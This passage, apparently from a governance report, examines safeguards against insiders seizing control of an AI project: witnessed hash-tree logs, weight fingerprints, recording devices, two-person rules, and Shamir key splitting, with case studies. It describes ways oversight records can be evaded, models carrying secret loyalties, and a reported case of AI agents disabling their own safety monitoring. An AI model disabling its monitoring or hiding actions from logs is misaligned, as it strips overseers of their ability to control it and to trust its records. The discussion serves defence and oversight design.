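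Certificate Transparency, which Laurie helped design, puts certificates in public logs built on hash trees. A website's owner can search the logs, or pay someone to search them, for certificates the owner never requested. The logs do not check whether a certificate is genuine. When a log's operator accepts a certificate, it returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the certificate to the log. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from at least two logs with different operators, and from three logs if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. Chrome rejects a certificate without these receipts.

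Google, Cloudflare, the non-profit Let's Encrypt and some small organisations run logs. So do DigiCert and Sectigo, two companies that issue certificates themselves. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that DigiCert gets its receipts from its own logs and Google's, and that Sectigo uses one of its own and one of Google's. Without Chrome's rule about different operators, either company could vouch for itself. By analogy, a member could host the log of their own department's work as long as another member hosted a second copy.

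MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* divides the checking between auditors, which verify that the log includes what it should and only ever grows, and monitors, which search it for certificates that should not exist. Software can audit the log without understanding the entries, but monitoring requires someone who knows what should be there, and site owners have sometimes overlooked false certificates that were plainly visible.

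An accident in 2021 showed how little an operator can change in a log without anyone noticing. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Ayer's monitoring program downloaded more than 65 million entries from a log named Yeti 2022 and calculated a root that differed from the published one. He traced the fault to a single entry whose hash had one flipped bit, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed the wrong root, and signing a second one for the same number of entries would have looked like cheating. Yeti 2022 stopped accepting certificates, but websites kept working because their certificates also carried receipts from other logs.

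A controlling group would need a spare log for the same reason. It should also expect sabotage, since a member who cannot falsify the log may try to break it just before doing something they want to hide.

Certificate Transparency is good evidence that the technique works at a very large scale, but it has advantages that a controlling group would lack. Anyone can watch its logs, and many companies have a commercial interest in doing so. A private log about AI might have only five readers, possibly including the culprit.

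### When members see different histories

These proofs protect the members only if they all see the same log. Suppose the operator keeps two versions, one that records a midnight copy of the model weights and one that omits it, and shows the first to an inspector and the second to the other members. Each version is a consistent history with its own root, so each passes every test. Security engineers call this a split view. Laurie and his co-authors acknowledge that their specification does not prevent it, so users have to trust each log's operator to some extent.

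The remedy is independent witnesses. A witness is a computer outside the operator's control that stores the latest root it has seen from a log. To get a new root accepted, the operator sends it to the witness with a proof that the new log extends the old one. The witness checks the proof and signs the root if the proof is valid. It never needs to read the entries, so it costs very little to run. Members accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it, and an honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories.

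Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses. A Google team runs one, the privacy company Mullvad runs another, and the third belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation. The signatures add less than a second to each update.

In a controlling group of five, each member could run a witness, and the group would have to choose how many signatures to require. If a root needs signatures from k of the n witnesses, any two sets of k witnesses share at least 2k − n witnesses. Those shared witnesses would have to sign both histories, so a split view requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

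| Signatures required out of five | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A simple majority is weak because a member who controls the log and one witness could get two colleagues' witnesses to sign one history and the other two to sign a second, then add their own signature to both. Valsorda's two-of-three rule has the same weakness in principle, since Geomys runs both the log and a witness. He notes that with a lower threshold, such as three out of ten, the people who monitor the log should regularly see signatures from at least eight witnesses. For five members, requiring four signatures looks best. Three members would have to conspire to get two histories signed, and the log could keep running if one witness broke or its operator refused to sign.

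Members who meet every week can also each bring the root for the same number of entries, on paper, and compare. If any two honest members have been shown different histories, this will reveal it, even if the other three are conspiring. They should compare all 64 characters, because a computer could quickly construct two histories whose roots agree in the first eight.

Five witnesses give much less protection if the same technician maintains them all, or if the project's AI wrote the software for each, because a single failure could then compromise all five. Members should buy and house their own machines and have people they trust read the software. Reading it is feasible because the programs can be short. Valsorda added the whole transparency system to his directory in fewer than 500 lines, although those lines rely on existing libraries.

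An operator can also deceive people by freezing the log. If the software keeps showing a member yesterday's root, the signatures are all valid but today's entries are missing. Valsorda's first version didn't check for this in its monitoring mode. His solution is to check the time on the witnesses' signatures. A controlling group could do the same and reject any root more than a few minutes old.

Someone who could forge signatures could invent a root that all five witnesses seemed to have approved. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, though not in the US government's post-quantum standards, which aim to resist future quantum computers. A new log should therefore use those standards from the start and allow the group to replace its algorithms later.

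Post-quantum signatures are large, which is inconvenient for websites that send them with every connection. A signature under one of the US standards takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a popular older method. But five witnesses that each sign once a minute would produce only about 17 megabytes of signatures a day, so a controlling group has little reason to save space.

### Fingerprints for model weights

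Once training ends, the weights are a large file, so anyone with the file can hash it. The group can log this hash as the model's official fingerprint and later check that the model in use still matches it. Google does something similar for software written in the Go programming language. It logs a hash for each version of a package, and when a programmer downloads a package, the standard tool checks its hash against the log.

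Such a check would reveal a member who secretly replaced the approved model with an altered one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating it regularly while the model is in use, preferably through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, the server could run an altered model and still return the official hash when a member asked for it.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the weights have not changed since somebody took the fingerprint, not that the model was sound at that time. If a member had trained a secret loyalty into the model the week before, the fingerprint would still match. The AI in Alex Kastner's scenario, whose secret loyalty predates the committee, would pass every check the committee ran. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the standing instructions or show how many copies of the weights exist.

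Hashes do not measure the size of a change. Engineers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version has a completely different hash from the original. So would a version with one weight altered, or all of them. The log would therefore need an entry for each legitimate version explaining how engineers made it from the previous one, and someone would have to repeat those steps to check that they produce the same file.

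Training is harder to record because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full history might have to include the weights before and after each step, the data used, the random numbers and several other things, and they expect storage to become a major bottleneck. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes, even without the other items.

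Saving only the hash of each snapshot would take 3.2 megabytes. But to check a hash after the snapshot is deleted, an inspector would have to repeat that part of the training and get exactly the same weights. Repeated runs do not normally produce identical weights, because thousands of chips may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences are enough to change the hash. Banerjee and Aarne consider exactly repeatable training a promising research topic.

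A workable compromise might be to keep a full snapshot every thousand steps, which would take 200 terabytes in this example, and to log hashes of all the training data. Inspectors could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether the results were close to the saved weights. They would have to decide how large a difference to allow, and someone clever might hide a small change within that margin.

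### Actions that never reach the log

A hash tree protects the entries in a log, but it cannot show that an event was never recorded. If an administrator switches off the recording program, copies the weights and switches the program back on, the log will contain no entry for the copying, yet all its proofs will still work and every honest witness will still sign it.

Certificate Transparency deals with this by having browsers reject unlogged certificates. An authority can still issue one in secret, but it won't work in browsers that enforce the rule. A newer draft standard, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026), goes further by making logging part of how an authority creates a certificate. According to Google, an authority cannot issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. Chrome is already trying the design on real internet traffic. In May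 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) announced that Chrome would let outside organisations submit test versions of the systems that co-sign these trees.

A controlling group could similarly make its equipment block any unlogged action. The storage system would release the weights, and the datacenter would start a training run, only after receiving a receipt with four witnesses' signatures. This proposal is untested. Because an AI project owns both the weights and the equipment that guards them, a member in charge of the storage software could remove the check. The web mostly avoids this weakness because certificate authorities do not control the browsers that reject their certificates.

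The group would also have to decide what happens when the log is down. Chrome stops enforcing its rule if it can't get a fresh list of approved logs for 70 days, because people still need to reach websites. For AI weights, the safer choice is to keep them locked. But work would then stop whenever the log failed, and members would soon press for an emergency bypass, which a plotter could exploit.

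If the equipment cannot block unlogged actions, the next best safeguard is to record actions in several places. Banerjee and Aarne point to write-once drives and to special audit-log devices that accept new entries but do not let the main computer erase old ones. Someone who takes over the computer can stop sending entries or send false ones, but cannot remove any traces of the break-in that the computer sent before they gained control. Entries should therefore leave the computer within a fraction of a second. If they are held for an hourly upload, an intruder has up to an hour to edit them.

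Comparing records from separate systems can also reveal omissions. The storage server might record that a member read 10 gigabytes overnight while the network equipment recorded 2 terabytes leaving the building, and neither figure would look strange alone. This works best if the two systems come from different suppliers and have different administrators, because otherwise one person could alter both figures to match.

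A gap in the record can also be a warning. Each recording device can number its entries and send a short signal every minute, even if it has nothing to report, so that the other members notice a missing number or a late signal. But equipment also fails for innocent reasons. If a project has 200 recording devices and each has one harmless gap a month, members will see nearly seven gaps a day and soon start ignoring them. The group could accept short gaps from minor devices but lock the weights whenever a recorder on the storage system had a gap, and keep them locked until two people had inspected the recorder.

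Recording safeguards don't work against an administrator who holds every permission. Many computer systems have an account that can install software, change the clock, read stored keys and decide what the recording program counts as an event. Someone with that account can turn off the recorder and keep sending the minute-by-minute signals that show it is running. The people who run the AI should therefore have no permissions on the recording systems, and those who run the recording systems should have none on the AI. The group can also divide the most powerful keys among several people.

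Separate job titles will not keep these roles apart if one executive can dismiss both administrators, because that executive could get the record altered without either password. Forethought recommends securing AI projects against their own senior executives. The head of the recording team should have a fixed term, and no single member should be able to cut it short or control the team's budget.

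AI agents can also weaken a record. OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A group that uses AI agents to maintain its computers should keep them out of the recording systems, however much time they would save.

### How much of this exists for AI

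Engineers have built and used most of the parts for the log itself. The software for hash trees and witnesses is free, and Valsorda's directory runs on it. A few products apply the idea to AI. In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. A customer's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log. This is probably the closest existing parallel to storage that refuses unlogged actions. It protects customers' data from Apple's staff, but Apple did not design it to show directors what a colleague does with a model.

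In April 2025, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a tool for signing AI models. The tool can record signatures in a public log. People who download a model can then check that nobody has altered it since the developer signed it, though the signature doesn't show what happened in training.

Broader records of how people train and use AI are mostly still proposals. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log training data, who approved each new model and what testing it had gone through, but they describe security against secret changes as seriously underdeveloped. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, goes further in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He wants every meaningful action by a model to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", and argues that no single model should control both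 a system's behaviour and the evidence about it. This separation would help against the common-cause failure in which a disloyal AI keeps its own records. But Nadella is concerned with untrustworthy models, and leaves each organisation in charge of its own controls. A controlling group would also have to protect the evidence from the organisation's leaders.

A small team could probably set up a witnessed log within weeks. The recording devices would take much longer, because each has to fit a particular storage system or computing cluster, and engineers would have to install them while the project kept running. The group should start with the systems that hold the weights, because nobody can undo a theft of the weights.

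## Requiring a second person for dangerous actions

Members can learn from a shared log within seconds that a colleague has copied the model weights, but by then the copy exists. If an action is irreversible, the group has to prevent any one member from completing it alone. The two-person rule does this for nuclear weapons and secret codes, and multi-party authorization does it for computer systems. Some AI companies already require two employees to approve certain access to model weights, but rules for employees do little to constrain the leaders who give them orders.

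### Two people who can both recognise a wrong act

*Nuclear Command and Control*, by the security engineer Ross Anderson, quotes a report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, describing a German airfield in the early 1960s. American nuclear bombs were loaded on quick-reaction aircraft with a German pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked how he would keep control if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a visiting weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

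Kennedy ordered technical locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. A lock stops a thief or a foreign pilot, but not an insider who knows how to open it. The two-person rule is meant to stop that insider. Under American rules, nobody may approach a nuclear weapon alone. In *Two-man rule*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2018) cites the US Air Force's explanation that the rule is meant to keep a lone person from making a mistake with a weapon or doing something unauthorised to it.

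The second person has to understand the work. American rules require both people to be able to spot a wrong step in the task at hand, so a guard who can't tell a battery change from sabotage does not count. An honest board member who has never seen a fine-tuning run would be just as unsuitable as the second person for one. That member would need a technical deputy who does not work for whoever wants the run.

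Equipment can enforce part of the rule. To launch the Titan II, an American Cold War missile, two officers had to turn two keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

The version of the rule used to protect secret codes is called two-person integrity. The most sensitive key material stays in a safe with two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. This guards against people like John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold the navy's code keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s, often after handling them alone. The rule has limits, because an insider can recruit others. Walker recruited a friend in the navy, Jerry Whitworth, to supply more keys.

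The best-known success took place on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the submarine to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to Anderson, three senior officers had to agree, and Vasily Arkhipov refused. Accounts of their conversation differ. Arkhipov was also chief of staff of the group of submarines to which B-59 belonged, which probably made him harder to overrule than an ordinary subordinate.

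### Splitting a key between people

For an AI, the safe would usually hold a digital key that decrypts the stored weights. Any member with a copy of the key can act alone, whether one member has it or all of them do.

Physical locks are a poor way to require that several people be present. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For each group of five, there must be a different lock that the group can't open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

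Shamir's method needs only one number per person. It uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and so on. Suppose five members want any three of them to be able to rebuild the secret number 7. The software picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

Member 1 receives q(1), which is 12. Members 2 to 5 receive 21, 34, 51 and 72. The secret is q(0), which nobody receives. Members 1, 2 and 3 can recover it together, because for any curve of this kind

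q(0) = 3 × q(1) − 3 × q(2) + q(3) = 36 − 63 + 34 = 7.

Any other three members can do the same with different multipliers. Members 1 and 2 alone know only that the secret is the third member's number minus 27.

With ordinary whole numbers, their two pieces would still reveal that the secret is odd. Shamir prevents this by using remainders after division by a large prime. Two pieces then fit every possible secret equally well, so no computer, however fast, can narrow down the possibilities. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 therefore can't affect the splitting, though they might affect the encryption that the key unlocks.

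The group can also draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out fresh pieces. If it does so every month, a spy who steals one piece in March and two in June can't combine the March piece with the June ones.

A dishonest member can still cheat when the group combines the pieces. Suppose member 3 submits 35 instead of 34. The calculation then gives 8, which doesn't unlock anything. But if member 3 learns the result, they can subtract 1 to get the real secret, 7, while the others have only the wrong number. Later versions of the method let everyone check that each piece is genuine.

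The computer that combines the pieces is another weak point, because whoever controls it could keep the key. Shamir imagined a machine for signing company cheques that would rebuild the key for a moment and then destroy it. In newer threshold signature schemes, each person's device produces part of a signature, and the whole key never exists in one place.

Splitting the key protects only stored copies of the weights. The servers have to decrypt them to run the model, and someone with full control of a server could copy them at that point. Members would therefore also need approval rules for server access.

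### Choosing the number of approvals

Suppose each of five members has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve a capture, and that each is independent of the others. If any three can act, the chance that there are enough corrupt members to do so is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Now suppose each member is also unreachable 10% of the time. The table shows both risks. Its last column adds a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a shared AI adviser persuading everyone to approve the wrong thing. All the inputs are invented.

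| Approvals needed out of five | Enough corrupt members to act alone | Too few members reachable | Risk of wrongful approval with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% | 44% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

Requiring three approvals seems the natural choice for ordinary dangerous actions. Requiring five instead cuts the risk from corrupt members almost a thousandfold, but only if nothing can defeat all the approvers at once. With the shared fault, requiring five lowers the total risk only from 5.8% to 5.0% and blocks legitimate work 41% of the time. The group would gain much more by giving members separate advisers than by requiring more approvals.

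The risk is higher once one member has decided to attempt capture. If two approvals are enough, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four members is also corrupt. If three are required, the chance that at least two of the others are corrupt is about 5%. If the plotter can't tell which colleagues are corruptible, there is only a 1% chance that two approached at random will both agree, and an honest one may raise the alarm.

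A rule that requires everyone to take part can fail even when experts use it. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society for people who study codes, held an online election that needed all three trustees to decrypt the result. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, lost his key. According to heise online's *WTF*, the society had to cancel the result after a month of voting for seven posts. It then reran the election under a rule that let any two of the three trustees decrypt the votes.

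Yung's loss was an accident, but a hostile member could "lose" a key on purpose. If every corrupt member in the example also refuses to approve legitimate work, a five-out-of-five rule blocks that work 65% of the time, and a three-out-of-five rule blocks it 5% of the time.

The number of approvals required can vary by action. Four would suit the few actions that could permanently hand over control of the AI, such as releasing the weights or changing whom the AI obeys, because waiting a day for a missing member would do little harm. Stopping something should be easier than starting it. Any single member might be allowed to halt a training run for 24 hours, but not to renew the halt alone, because a member who could stop work indefinitely could blackmail the others.

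This arithmetic assumes that approvers really check. Anderson warns against supposing that if one person misses an error one time in ten, five people will all miss it only one time in 100,000. People rely on each other and slack off, which is how the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from Minot to Louisiana in 2007.

### Rules that existed mostly on paper

By 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had taken about 1.5 million documents from the systems of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency then drew up 40 measures against insider threats, one of which required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms. In June 2015, it told Congress that it had completed 34 of the measures.

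The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven NSA measures for controlling privileged access. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that four were wholly or partly in place. The declassified text, posted by the National Security Archive, shows that only two of those four were fully effective, and the two-person rule was not one of those two. Auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three. When a rack is unlocked, one of two people who enter a machine room together can reach the equipment unobserved if the other looks away.

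The agency had also promised to reduce the number of people with special privileges, but it did not know how many such people it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that they could no longer produce. They revoked some users' privileges, made them reapply, and counted the result as a reduction, but the number later rose. For some measures, officials wrote the internal report after declaring the measure complete.

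The NSA replied that it had been acting urgently and was proud of its progress. The auditors accepted that it had worked in a changing situation, but stood by their findings. The public copy of their report has many redactions, so outsiders can't judge how easily someone could have exploited the gaps. Still, the agency's two-person rule was incomplete after three years, even though it had suffered a recent disaster, its director was demanding results and Congress was watching.

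People may also disable a safeguard because they dislike it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command resented the new locks on its Minuteman missiles and left the codes at eight zeros until 1977, while misleading presidents and defense secretaries about it. Anderson notes that others say the zeros applied to only one of the codes. An AI project's engineers would have similar temptations, and two who trust each other and are tired of waiting could share their passwords.

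### Approvers who could not see what they approved

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The wallet holding the money released funds only when at least three of the company's signers approved, and all the approvals were genuine.

The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet's software. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they altered the web page that the signers used to show a routine transfer while the signers' devices received a different request. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that this request gave the thieves control of the wallet. The altered page worked normally for everyone except Bybit. Each signer also had a separate hardware device that could have revealed the switch,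 but it displayed the details in a form that was hard to read. Bybit's AI system for spotting suspicious withdrawals did not stop the theft either.

All three people had relied on the same false information, so the second and third signatures added almost no protection. This is an example of the situation in the table's last column. Members of a controlling group would be at least as vulnerable if they all approved training runs based on a summary written by the project's AI.

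Rivas and colleagues think a simpler wallet, limited to a few kinds of transfer, might have prevented the theft because its requests would have been readable. A controlling group could likewise define a short list of permitted actions and show each one to the approver as a plain sentence, such as "copy model 14 to the northern datacenter". Any other action would need an extra approval and a day's delay. Each member should read the request on a device that no one else's staff can update, and the approval should cover the fingerprint of the exact file, so that nobody can swap the file afterwards.

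Training data is harder to check, because nobody can read 200,000 examples before approving a run. An approver could read a random sample. If planted bad examples make up 1% of the data, a sample of 300 will include at least one 95% of the time. If they make up 0.1%, that falls to 26%, and the approver still has to recognise a bad example. A second person's approval is therefore weaker protection for a training run than for copying the weights.

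### Deference and collusion

An approver may see that something is wrong and approve it anyway. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported an experiment in which an unknown doctor telephoned nurses on 22 hospital wards and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment with a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues first. Only two of eighteen were prepared to give the dose. The studies differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which change mattered most, but it seems worth giving anyone who may have to refuse a superior both familiarity with what they are approving and a chance to consult colleagues.

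In an AI project, the person requesting approval for a dangerous action may be able to fire the engineer who reviews the request, which makes that engineer a poor check. The requester should have no say over who the approver is or over the approver's job. Junior approvers should record their decisions before they learn what senior approvers think.

Two people of equal rank can also fail to check each other, because they may help each other cheat. In 2015, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi published an experiment in which pairs of people rolled dice in private. The first player rolled and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each player received that number of euros. Honest pairs would match one time in six. The pairs in the experiment reported a match about four fifths of the time, compared with a little over half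 for people who made both rolls alone. Pairs lied less when the two players did not gain equally.

Later evidence supports this. In 2021 Margarita Leib and colleagues, including Weisel and Shalvi, combined data from nearly 11,000 participants in similar studies. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. But groups lied less when lying hurt somebody else, as a capture plainly would. The participants were strangers in laboratories playing for small sums, which is very different from planning to seize an AI. Still, the studies suggest that corruption spreads between partners, which would make the table's assumption of independence too optimistic.

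Changing partners might make collusion less likely. In a 2004 experiment, Klaus Abbink found that bribery fell when officials did not face the same would-be briber each time. A group could draw approvers by lot for each request from the people with the necessary knowledge. It should also avoid pairing people who would both profit from the action, such as two executives whose bonuses depend on the same launch date.

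### The person whom the rule does not bind

America's two-person rule covers guards, technicians and launch crews, but not the president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, that the president need not consult anybody and that the president's code card only proves identity. A command center could then send the order to the launch crews within about a minute.

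Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles. The two officers in a crew turn their keys together to cast one vote, and two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if the six officers in the other three crews refused. The crews receive a message of about 150 characters that gives no reason for the attack, so they can hardly judge whether the attack is lawful, and they presume it is.

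The arrangement therefore stops a rogue crew from starting a war, and it also stops a few reluctant officers from blocking the president. A two-person rule that applies only below the top makes the system carry out one person's orders more reliably. An AI company could accidentally create the same arrangement. If every engineer needs a second signature, but an instruction from the chief executive is enough for both engineers to sign, the rule protects the AI from everyone except the chief executive.

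Presidents did not get this power through a careful comparison of alternatives. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. The government made presidential control formal policy in 1948. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's, and that "History had given him this power."

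There is a serious case for leaving it there. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, sets out four arguments, although he thinks it dangerous to trust any single person with the decision:

- A president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to respond.
- If two people must agree, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them or cutting them off.
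- Some decisions need one mind, as a ship needs one captain.
- Elected civilians should control nuclear weapons, because generals may be too ready to use them.

The first two arguments are the strongest. Wellerstein answers that the system could normally require several people but let one person act under conditions set in advance. He finds the ship's captain argument less convincing, noting that Plato used it to defend dictatorship. Two civilians could provide civilian control as well as one could.

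Defenders of the present system often argue that officers would disobey an insane order. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask questions and would have to refuse an illegal order. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Nixon's behaviour, told the military to check any launch order with him or Henry Kissinger. General Mark Milley gave similar instructions about Trump around the end of his first term. But Knight-Boyle points out that lower-ranking officers had no duty to follow either man's instructions. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told her he worried little about a president who suddenly went mad in peacetime, but that there was little protection against one who behaved erratically in a war.

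Wellerstein asks why nobody writes such a veto down if people count on it. An unwritten veto depends on who happens to be in the room and how brave they feel. It also gives soldiers a power over civilians that they do not have under official doctrine.

Several people have proposed a written rule that a US president must involve others before using nuclear weapons. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, who headed the Federation of American Scientists, wanted a committee of congressional leaders to approve any first use. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would require the president to get agreement from the vice-president and the speaker of the House, or whichever two people were next in line for the presidency, unless nobody could reach them in time. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defense secretary confirm that an order is genuine and the attorney general confirm that it is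 legal, except under enemy attack. Wellerstein expects small groups to work better than large ones, where everyone may leave the responsibility to someone else, but he also expects them to be prone to groupthink.

Knight-Boyle raises objections that would also apply to an AI project. Any exception for emergencies requires someone to decide first whether there is an emergency, and a dispute over that could cause dangerous delay. A veto for appointed officials also gives them power over an elected leader.

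Other nuclear states seem to divide the decision in different ways, though secrecy makes the details uncertain. In Russia, three people carry the briefcases that can authorise a strike, and at least two of them apparently have to agree. Israel may require the prime minister and the defense minister to agree. If one person holds both jobs, as has often happened, another minister takes the second role. China is believed to require the heads of two committees to agree, but when Wellerstein wrote, the same man headed both. Wellerstein concludes that a system that relies on two offices as a check must not let one person hold both.

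Most of the arguments for sole authority are weaker when the authority is over an AI. Changing the model specification, starting a training run, and copying the weights can all wait a few days for approval. An enemy gains little from knowing that four people must approve these actions. A member who claims there is no time to consult the others should have to say which action can't wait.

Sometimes a person will have a good reason to act without a second person's approval, such as a cyberattack in progress. Google's engineers recommend multi-party authorization for potentially unsafe actions, but also an emergency bypass (a "breakglass mechanism") in case the permission system fails. They advise restricting the bypass to a small team, allowing some uses only from rooms with extra physical security, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. For an AI project, the bypass should also allow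 only certain actions. It might let one person disconnect a datacenter or shut down a model without waiting for approval, but it should not let anyone copy the weights, retrain the model or change whom it obeys.

### What binds people who write their own rules

A launch officer who breaks the two-person rule answers to superiors, but the members of a controlling group may have none, so they could change the rule. Software companies have faced a small version of this problem. The data company Snowflake lets customers require several approvals for risky changes, and its *Multi-party Approval* says that every such policy must also require approval for changes to the policy itself. Otherwise, one administrator could turn off the safeguard. The same protection covers the list of approvers and the sign-on system that verifies who they are.

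The rule for changing the rules has to be at least as strict as the strictest rule it can change. If releasing the weights takes four approvals but any three members can lower that number, then three members can release the weights. If one member can appoint substitutes for absent colleagues, that member may be able to release them alone. Members should therefore look for the easiest route to each dangerous action rather than rely on the rule written for that action.

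The easiest way around a rule requiring several people is sometimes hidden in the technology. Shamir shows how to give a company's president three pieces of a key, each vice-president two and other executives one. If signing requires three pieces, the president can sign alone. Shamir offered this as a convenience, which it may be for signing cheques. But a group that believed it had a three-person rule would want to know how many pieces each person held. It would have to check again after every death or resignation, because a piece might pass to someone who already held one. Anderson warns that a commander's deputy must not end up with both halves of a key.

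The group could also protect its rules by waiting thirty days before any change that loosens them takes effect, so that members who agreed under pressure could change their minds. Changes that tighten the rules could take effect at once. The delay would do little against a patient majority, but it would keep a single member from loosening the rules quickly during a crisis.

A stronger measure is to give one indispensable piece of the key to somebody outside the group, such as a court-appointed custodian. The group could do its ordinary work without the custodian, but could not loosen its own rules. Nobody appears to have tried this with an AI project's leaders. It would work only if the storage equipment could not act without the custodian's piece. Because the members own the equipment, they would have to let the custodian's engineers inspect it, and the other members would still need enough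 power to resist anyone who tried to replace the equipment.

The custodian must also be independent of every member. If a head of government in the group can appoint the custodian, dismiss the engineers and choose the judge who hears any complaint, that one person may in effect control all of their decisions.

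## Noticing a breach and acting in time

Approval rules will sometimes fail. The other members then have to notice the breach in the log, agree on a response and carry it out before the damage becomes permanent. Noticing the breach can easily take the longest of these three steps.

### A public log that nobody was watching

The internet company Cloudflare runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that helps millions of devices find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker might have used one to impersonate the service to devices that trusted Fina. Fina entered the certificates in the public Certificate Transparency logs, but nobody complained publicly until September 2025.

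Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, since it runs some of those logs and warns its customers about unexpected certificates. The company admitted in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it "failed three times". Its system did not raise alerts for certificates that covered numerical addresses. Its filters could not separate suspicious certificates from the huge number of legitimate ones, which staff had no time to review by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own sites.

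Cloudflare staff also misjudged two direct warnings, which arrived through the company's own reporting programme on 2 and 3 September. The right team took notice only after a message appeared on a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) notes that three of the certificates were still valid that day.

Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, though it could not check Fina's claim to have destroyed the keys. Cloudflare called the detection lucky, because most software that uses such services also accepts certificates that don't appear in any log.

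If a log with thousands of possible readers can go unread for eighteen months, a controlling group can't assume that five busy members will read theirs. But Cloudflare knew which certificates it had requested, so software could have flagged all the others without judging whether they looked suspicious. A controlling group that requires approval for dangerous actions has a similar list of approved requests, so any copying of the model weights that isn't on the list is a breach, even if it looks ordinary.

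### Six nuclear missiles in the wrong place

On the morning of 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota collected twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale in Louisiana. The missiles hung in two racks of six, called pylons. Other staff should already have removed the nuclear warheads from both pylons but had done so for only one. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff had decided to replace one of the scheduled pylons with another. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used day to day, so the crew collected the original pylon with six live warheads on it.

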